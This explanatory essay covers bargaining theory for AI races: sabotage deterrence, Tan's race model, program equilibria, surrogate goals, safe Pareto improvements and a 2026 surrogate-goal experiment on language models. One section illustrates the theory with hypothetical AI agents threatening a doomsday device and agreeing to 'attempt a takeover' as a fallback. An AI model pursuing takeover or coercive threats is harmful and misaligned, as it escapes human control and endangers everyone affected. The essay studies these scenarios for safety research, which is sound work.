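A builder who fears sabotage has reasons to work in secret and to finish quickly. Secrecy would be expensive. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, while rivals could attack it during construction. Wildeford and Delaney reply that developers may learn to spread the work over many smaller sites.

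Haste may be the greater danger. Suppose a careful project takes four years and has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, while a rushed one takes two years and has a 30 per cent chance. Without sabotage, the builder prefers the careful project because it succeeds 90 per cent of the time instead of 70. Now suppose sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of ending either project in any year.

| Chance of sabotage succeeding each year | Careful project succeeds | Rushed project succeeds | Builder's choice | Chance of catastrophe |
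|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 70% | Careful | 10% |
| 20% | 37% | 45% | Rushed | 19% |
| 60% | 2% | 11% | Rushed | 5% |

Moderately effective sabotage nearly doubles the chance of catastrophe, because the builder hurries to finish before the sabotage happens. Very effective sabotage halves the chance. These figures are for a builder that goes ahead in every case and would otherwise have been careful. A builder already racing a rival may have been rushing anyway, in which case any sabotage would help.

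Better security at AI projects could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for mutual deterrence over an all-out race, but warns that if projects became very hard to hack or secretly sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

### Why a shared danger may not slow a race

States might need to threaten each other even if they all understood the danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even rational states might race towards a disaster they expected to share. In his model, two states each decide when to release an artificial general intelligence (AGI). The longer they spend on safety research, the more likely the AGI is to be safe. If it is safe, the first state to release it takes nearly all the benefit, but if it isn't, both suffer the same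 disaster.

Suppose the AGI has an even chance of being safe, the prize is worth 60, releasing the AGI costs 10, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each state. The first state to release it can expect 30 from the prize, minus 50 for the disaster and 10 for the cost, or −30. The other state gets no prize but faces the same risk of disaster, so it can expect −50.

| Each state's loss in the disaster | First to release | The other state | Advantage of being first |
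|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 20 |
| 1,000 | −480 | −500 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | −499,980 | −500,000 | 20 |

The advantage of being first is always 20, because the disaster is equally likely to hit both states whichever of them releases the AGI. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which states race even though they expect to lose by it. If the disaster would cause a loss of 100, this region runs from 20 to 120. If the loss would be 1,000, the upper limit rises to 1,020. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which states race against their own interests.

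Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. A worse war then makes attacking less attractive, because a state can avoid the war by waiting. In the AGI race, waiting doesn't protect a state if the other goes ahead.

But the argument compares only being first with being second, and leaves out the possibility that neither state releases the AGI, in which case both get 0, which is better than −30. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, each state has an even chance of being first if both try to release. A state should then wait if it thinks the other is less than 75 per cent likely to try. If the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to about 98 per cent. A greater danger does encourage restraint, unless each state is almost certain that the other will go ahead.

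Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, whereas in his the opponent is already racing. He also expects that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything, though it might if it convinced each state that the other had become more cautious.

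Disagreement about whose AGI would be safer makes the race worse. Suppose each state thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance. Being first then lowers the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points in each state's eyes, which adds 10 to the advantage of winning if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and 100 if it would mean a loss of 1,000. The leaders who most fear a disaster may therefore race hardest, because each believes the world is safer if they win.

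Sabotage could help here because its harm falls mainly on the state trying to be first. In the table, an extra loss of more than 20 for the first state alone would remove its reason to race, even if the shared disaster meant a loss of 1,000,000. Tan suggests a financial version, in which a state would lose a large deposit if it released an AGI without a safety certificate. To make the states wait until release was in their combined interest, the deposit would have to be twice each state's loss in the disaster. He admits that nobody could pay this if the disaster were global, though a smaller deposit would still help.

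The inspections that MAIM depends on would have mixed effects in Tan's model. A state that knew its rival was far behind could spend more time on safety, but a state that learned its rival was about to win might release its own unsafe AGI in self-defence. Under MAIM, it could try to sabotage the rival's project instead.

### Accepting, persuading and agreeing

A state that fears a rival's AI could accept it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb, and the two countries never fought a nuclear war. Acceptance avoids a conflict over the project but lets the rival decide how much risk everyone will take. Persuasion is also safe to try. It might work if the danger is that the AI will escape control, because the builder would suffer too, but it is less promising if the danger is that the builder will succeed.

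An agreement between states would have to settle how safe an AI must be before anyone could use it and what its owner could use it for, since a safe AI in a rival's hands could still be a weapon. The states would also have to check that everyone complied, for example by monitoring large data centres or giving each state a switch that could stop the other's biggest projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a purely voluntary pause because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja see threats of sabotage as a way to make rivals accept inspections and then to enforce an agreement.

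Iran's nuclear programme shows how states can combine these methods. Sabotage delayed it, and sanctions helped bring about an agreement in 2015 under which Iran accepted limits and inspections. The United States left the agreement three years later. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's programme by force, but Iran, unlike China and the United States, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

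Threats alone also can't assure a state that it will be safe if it stops building. A state that expects its rival to continue may see stopping as worse than being sabotaged. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore proposes that states rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also of the RAND Corporation, propose making the American AI industry more resilient to attacks and setbacks, so that the country doesn't have to join an all-out race. Another RAND publication argues that a state that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it was somewhat better at managing risks and recovering from shocks. If so, Tan's assumption that the first state takes nearly everything is too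 strong. In the example above, giving the second state a quarter of the prize would cut the advantage of being first from 20 to 5. But resilience helps only in disasters that leave something to rebuild, and the worst outcome that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear would leave nothing.

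## Can bargaining be arranged so that a failed threat does less harm?

Threats sometimes fail even when both sides reason well, and a party that has committed to one must then carry it out. Some researchers have looked for ways to make that failure less destructive. The parties would bargain as before, but if they didn't reach a deal, the outcome would be milder than the threatened disaster. Most of this work concerns AI systems, because they may be able to show each other exactly how they will act, which governments can't.

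### Programs that read each other

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both get 3. If one player submitted a program that defects instead, the other's program would also defect and the first player would get 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of stable pair a *program equilibrium* in 2004, although *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022)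 traces the program itself back to 1984. Submitting the program is a conditional commitment to cooperate only with someone who has made the same commitment.

The program is also fragile, because one extra space in the other player's code would make it defect. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a less fragile program, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one run cooperates outright. If the probability is 5 per cent, this takes 20 runs on average. With three players, each run starts almost two more on average, so the number can keep growing.

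Letting players read each other's programs doesn't determine who gets what. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) summarises Tennenholtz's result as showing that any outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. The opening threat game has one equilibrium in which the target concedes and another in which the threatener leaves the target alone.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give an example of how bargaining can fail. Two AI assistants are choosing a time for their owners to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both owners get 0. Each assistant submits a program that always insists on its owner's favourite slot, because it thinks the other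 will probably give way. As a result, the owners never meet, even though each program could read the other perfectly.

### Better whatever would have happened

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. An even split is a Pareto improvement on a clash, but the parties may not expect a clash. If two parties are dividing 100 and each is confident that the other will yield and leave it 60, each sees an even split as a loss of 10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that a party might feign this confidence to get better terms.

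In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed addressing this with a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The parties therefore don't have to predict who would have won or agree on what is fair.

In the 2022 version, the parties hand the decision to representatives and can jointly give them goals that differ from the parties' own. To show that everyone gains, Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

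### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

Tobias Baumann had already suggested in 2017 that people give their bargaining agents a *surrogate goal*, which is an extra goal added so that opponents will threaten it instead of what those people really value.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, she still loses $100, but Bob is unharmed.

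Suppose Alice would gain $300 if Bob left the market. Bob would lose $400 by leaving and $1,000 from the advertisements, and his agent gives in 80 per cent of the time.

| Alice's threat | How often the agent gives in | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 80% | $220 | $520 |
| Burning money | 80% | $220 | $320 |
| Burning money | 60% | $140 | $240 |

The surrogate goal saves Bob $200 on average and costs Alice nothing. But the agent has to take the new threat as seriously as the old one. If it gives in to the new threat only 60 per cent of the time, as in the last row, Alice will go back to threatening advertisements.

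If the agent treats both threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, although this would hurt Bob if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the harmless threat a little cheaper for her. If the agent responded to her burning $90 as it would to her spending $100 on advertisements, her average gain would rise to $222.

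Greatly reducing the threatener's loss from a failed threat would encourage threats. In the opening threat game, the threatener gains by binding itself only if the chance of refusal is below one in six. If a surrogate threat cut its loss from a refusal from 50 to 5, that threshold would rise to two in three.

This makes surrogate goals hard to use against threats of mutual destruction. A state that would lose nearly everything in a nuclear war can't easily find a harmless act that it would want to avoid nearly as much. Where a suitable act exists, outsiders may gain the most, even if neither party cares about them, because the war that would have harmed them is no longer part of the threat.

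The target also has to be able to change what it cares about. *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists whether people could psychologically adopt a surrogate goal as an open question. A government could hardly persuade a rival that it minded money being burned as much as losing a city. A developer could try to build an AI agent with such a goal, but opponents would still have to believe that the agent had it.

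### Keeping the demands and dropping the doomsday device

Another approach leaves the parties' goals alone and changes what they do after their demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI agents negotiate over the values of a far more capable successor. Agent A demands a 50 per cent share for its own values. Agent B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so B sets off the device.

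Suppose the agents submit *renegotiation programs* instead. Each program makes its original demand and, if the other side refuses, proposes that both attempt a takeover without any doomsday device. Each program reads the other, finds that their demands conflict, and checks whether their proposals match. They do, so both agents attempt a takeover without the device. If the proposals had differed, each agent would have carried out its original plan.

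Agent A still demands 50 per cent and agent B still demands 80 per cent, so the change favours neither of them. If the device would leave each agent at −1,000 and an ordinary struggle is worth 20 to each, each gains 1,020 from having the struggle instead whenever their demands clash. B also keeps the device for opponents that won't renegotiate.

An ordinary struggle between powerful AI systems could still be terrible for everyone else. A better fallback would be for both sides to simulate the war and accept the result, if they trusted the simulation. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions two rough historical precedents. One is single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies. The other is counting coup, in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. But an army whose champion lost could still attack, so single combat worked only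 if the losers kept their word.

### A floor under the losses

Every party gains if all of them renegotiate, but one might still refuse for fear that its willingness to accept a fallback would encourage others to push harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked when a purely self-interested party would renegotiate anyway.

Their first result is that being willing to renegotiate never makes a party worse off if it is certain that others won't punish it for this. If the other side won't renegotiate, or proposes something different, the party does what it would have done anyway. If the proposals match, it does at least as well as it would have without renegotiating.

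Their main result is that, under their assumptions, each party can secure at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is *efficient* if nobody could gain without someone else losing. In the scheduling example, the two efficient outcomes are the owners' favourite slots. Each owner gets 1 from the other's favourite slot, so each can secure at least 1 instead of 0. When two parties are dividing 100, the efficient outcomes include those in which one party takes everything, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.

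A floor of 0 does not help a party get a good share, but it is much better than a clash that leaves both parties at −1,000. In effect, the floor ensures that no party ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. The doomsday example does not guarantee this, because an agent might do worse in an ordinary struggle than by giving in.

To reach the floor, each party lists the outcomes it would accept instead of a conflict, and the list can depend on the other party's program. If the lists overlap, the programs pick an outcome from the overlap. A party can safely add outcomes that raise the other side's payoff no higher than that side's floor. In the division of 100, an opponent that caused a clash by demanding too much would then get 0, no more than it would get by conceding everything, so it gains nothing by provoking a clash to reach the fallback.

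DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that their method can't guarantee more than the floor. They assume that the parties choose their programs at the same time, know each other's payoffs, and can read each other's code exactly. The parties must also be certain that nobody will punish them for adding these extra outcomes to their lists. Two governments in a crisis would meet almost none of these conditions.

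The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, has since found a weakness in the published method. A party using it offers the floor to any opponent that uses the same general procedure, however aggressively, so the opponent has little to lose by pushing harder. The Center thinks it can fix this by having the party offer the floor only on certain conditions, but hasn't confirmed that the fix works. It also has unpublished work suggesting that the parties may not need to choose at the same time.

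### Would a softer conflict make parties greedier?

A fallback may lead parties to demand more, just as insurance may lead people to take less care. In the earlier example of two parties who could each secretly commit to taking 60 out of 100, each committed 1 per cent of the time if it would lose 950 in a clash. If a fallback reduced that loss to 0, each would commit 20 per cent of the time.

| | Each party's loss in a clash | Chance that each commits | Chance of a clash | Average for each party |
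|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 950 | 1% | 0.01% | 49.9 |
| Fallback, same behaviour | 0 | 1% | 0.01% | Almost 50 |
| Fallback, greedier behaviour | 0 | 20% | 4% | 48 |

If the parties adjust their behaviour to the fallback, they do worse on average than without it. Outsiders still gain, provided the fallback really is harmless to them. The parties also gain if they are likely to misjudge each other. In the earlier case where each committed half the time by mistake, the fallback would leave each about 238 better off on average.

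The usual reply is that a party should accept a fallback only if the other side's demands don't depend on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two versions of this condition. *Participation independence* means that an agent demands the same amount whether or not its opponent has agreed to the fallback. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that its opponent wouldn't agree. An agent that demands 60 per cent from everybody meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known there would be no fallback.

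The second condition is stricter and harder to check, because it concerns what an agent would have done with different knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether it is necessary. A surrogate goal might make either condition easier to meet if the agent adopts it before deciding what to demand. The agent would then mind having surrogate threats carried out, so it would have a reason to keep its demands moderate. If its owner set the demands first, knowing that any failed threat would be harmless to him, he would have less reason to moderate them.

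An opponent that refuses to take part might also bargain harder against anyone known to accept fallbacks. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that it won't, and the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a reason. If an agent offers its fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder, an opponent that does will lose the offer. But this works only if opponents respond to the details of the agent's program. An opponent afraid of being exploited might ignore the details and respond only to whether the agent uses fallbacks at all.

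### Which improvement, and why stop there?

The parties may also want different improvements. In the scheduling example, each assistant would like the fallback to be its own owner's favourite slot, so the original dispute would start again. Lists help because the assistants can agree on the third slot without giving up hope of a better one. If their lists don't overlap, they have the same conflict they would have had anyway.

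Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often such disagreements arise by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each of seven sizes. Players could find improvements much more often when the arrangement let them pay each other, but choosing between the improvements tended to be harder. Payments give the players more ways to make both better off, but also more ways to shift the gains from one to the other.

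Oesterheld has raised a different problem with the theory. Even if a surrogate goal makes everyone better off than under their original strategies, this doesn't show that a party should adopt it, because that party might do better still with a third strategy. In the example above, a surrogate goal reduces Bob's average loss from $520 to $320. But if Alice would back off from an agent that always refused, Bob could reduce his loss to nothing by building one.

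One answer is to look for changes that improve on *every* strategy a party might use, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do. Another is for Bob to adopt the surrogate goal first and then decide separately how his agent should respond to threats. He can still refuse them all. If Alice carries out her threat anyway, she burns her own money and Bob loses nothing. So the surrogate goal seems useful even with a refusal policy, as long as Alice would have been willing to switch to the harmless threat.

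The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements without being told to, but isn't confident enough to rely on this. Its 2026 agenda is mostly about stopping AI systems and their developers from accidentally ruling out such improvements. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend rash commitments of this kind, and says that in its experience the models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

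### Testing surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported the first experiment on surrogate goals, which tested whether a language model could learn to treat a threat to burn money exactly as it would treat an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn an equivalent amount of its own money in the surrogate version.

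They compared four methods:

- a single prompt explaining surrogate goals and telling the model to adopt one
- *fine-tuning*, or further training, on examples of the desired responses
- a three-step procedure, in which the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original
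- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting

Fine-tuning came closest to making the responses match, and the three-step procedure was a close second. The single prompt did much worse.

A surrogate goal should also leave the agent's other behaviour unchanged. An agent that cared about burnt money in general might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an artist who burned banknotes. To check, Oesterheld and colleagues used another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 when it didn't. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on general tests,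 mainly because the model refused to answer more often.

The three-step procedure therefore looks like the best choice overall, but it often failed on the weakest model, GPT-3.5, which gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios because it refused to rewrite so many of the threats.

The fine-tuning was also on GPT-3.5, in April 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how newer models would behave. The researchers also had to rewrite the instructions until the models gave in to some threats and not others. Before that, some models never gave in, which would have made the test trivial, and others gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

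The threats in the experiment are small and mostly commercial, and the model can only give in or refuse. A state under threat could also arm, look for allies or attack first, and it isn't clear what the equivalents would be when the threat is harmless. The experiment shows that developers can make a model respond to both kinds of threat in much the same way. But a surrogate goal protects nobody unless opponents believe in it and change their threats, and the experiment has no threatener to test this. Opponents might find the three-step procedure more credible, because they could inspect the code that controls the steps more easily than a model's training.

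### Promises that outsiders can check

Governments can't read each other's programs, but they can see whether a rival has done what it promised. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, designed improvements that require only this kind of check. In their example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by making a diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy, and if both send their navies, they fight.

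Each country secretly writes "navy" or "announcement" on paper instead of acting, and they reveal their choices at the same time. They have promised in advance to use a public lottery to turn each result into action.

| What the countries choose | Payoffs if they act directly | Payoffs if they write it down |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcements | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One chooses its navy | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
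| Both choose their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries face the same choice on a different scale and should choose as they would have before. Neither is ever worse off. (The paper's own table gives −5.5 in the last row, which doesn't fit this formula. An even lottery between war and joint control would give −4.)

The last row is also where the scheme is weakest. If both countries write "navy", there is a 50 per cent chance that they will have to fight a war neither wants, and both will be tempted to break the promise. But if they expected to break it, they would have less reason to avoid writing "navy". The scheme halves the chance that a clash ends in war, but the remaining risk is needed to keep both countries bargaining as they would without the scheme.

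In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld replace the destruction that follows a failed threat with a payment. In their version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash, while every other outcome is worth 6 to the two of them together. The drivers agree never to crash. If both choose not to swerve, they take one of the better outcomes and together pay an outsider 24, which leaves each of them at −9, the same as in a crash. The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If it thinks the chance of a crash is one in 36, it should be willing to pay up to two-thirds of a unit, which the drivers share. This works only if the parties can afford to pay as much as they would have lost in the disaster, which nobody could do for a nuclear war.

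### A delay before commitments bind

Safe Pareto improvements reduce the damage when commitments clash. The "boomerang" protocol is meant to give the parties time to discover the clash and undo it. The name comes from a version of the game of Chicken in which a driver who throws away his steering wheel gets one last chance to catch it.

Under the protocol, every commitment is provisional for a fixed period, say one minute. Before the minute ends, the party that made the commitment submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. A later committer's decision can depend on an earlier committer's, but not the other way round. Suppose one driver commits to going straight and the other does the same a second later, before seeing the first commitment. The second driver can submit "I withdraw unless the first driver does". The first driver keeps his commitment, the second withdraws, and they don't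 crash.

Sealing the decisions stops anyone from making a commitment firm early. If a party could prove during the minute that it wouldn't withdraw, it would win, so everyone would race to prove this first. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a sealed decision too soon cancel the commitment.

The delay makes a party willing to withdraw harder to exploit, because nobody can be firm for the first minute. The driver who commits first still has the advantage, so the race to commit continues, but a tie is much less dangerous. The delay also leaves time for a better deal. In one version of the example, the second driver would lose 20 by swerving, while the first would gain 10. They could instead both stop, with the second driver paying the first 1 and admitting that the first is braver. The first driver would then gain 11, and the second would lose only 1.

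The hard part is getting everyone to use the system. It needs a trusted network or international body to record commitments, and parties must find it difficult to bind themselves anywhere else. A government that wanted to make its commitment firm immediately could build a doomsday machine without registering it. A party could also make its commitment firm early by hiring a reliable agent to submit its decision and publicly announcing what the agent would submit. Even a party that followed the rules could refuse to withdraw after committing second, hoping to gain a reputation for ruthlessness.

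### Bargaining rules that ignore threats

The remedies described so far leave extortion profitable. In the surrogate goal example, Alice still gains $220 on average by threatening Bob. Some theorists would prefer a rule for dividing gains under which no one profits from making threats.

Nash's rule with threats gave 70 out of 100 to a party whose threat would hurt the other side more than itself. A threat-resistant rule would start from what each party would get if neither set out to hurt the other. In that example, both would start from 0 and get 50. In 2022, a researcher writing as Diffractor proposed the *ROSE value* (short for "random-order surplus extraction") in an attempt to extend this idea to more complicated games. In the simplest case, it gives each party 50, the average of what that party would get if a coin toss decided who could take the entire 100.

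Such a rule would remove the reason to make threats if everyone followed it. But a party that can get 70 by threatening has no reason to accept a rule that gives it 50, and the parties may disagree about which acts count as threats. If only the target follows the rule, the target is in effect refusing to give in, and there is the same danger that the threatener will go ahead anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees an advantage in safe Pareto improvements because they don't require the parties to agree on what is fair, which even advanced AI systems might fail to do.

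A target could use both by insisting on 50, as the threat-resistant rule requires, and offering a fallback that would replace the disaster if the threatener insisted on 70. Once their demands had clashed, the threatener would gain nothing by rejecting the fallback. But it might reject the fallback beforehand if it thought fear of the disaster would make the target give in.
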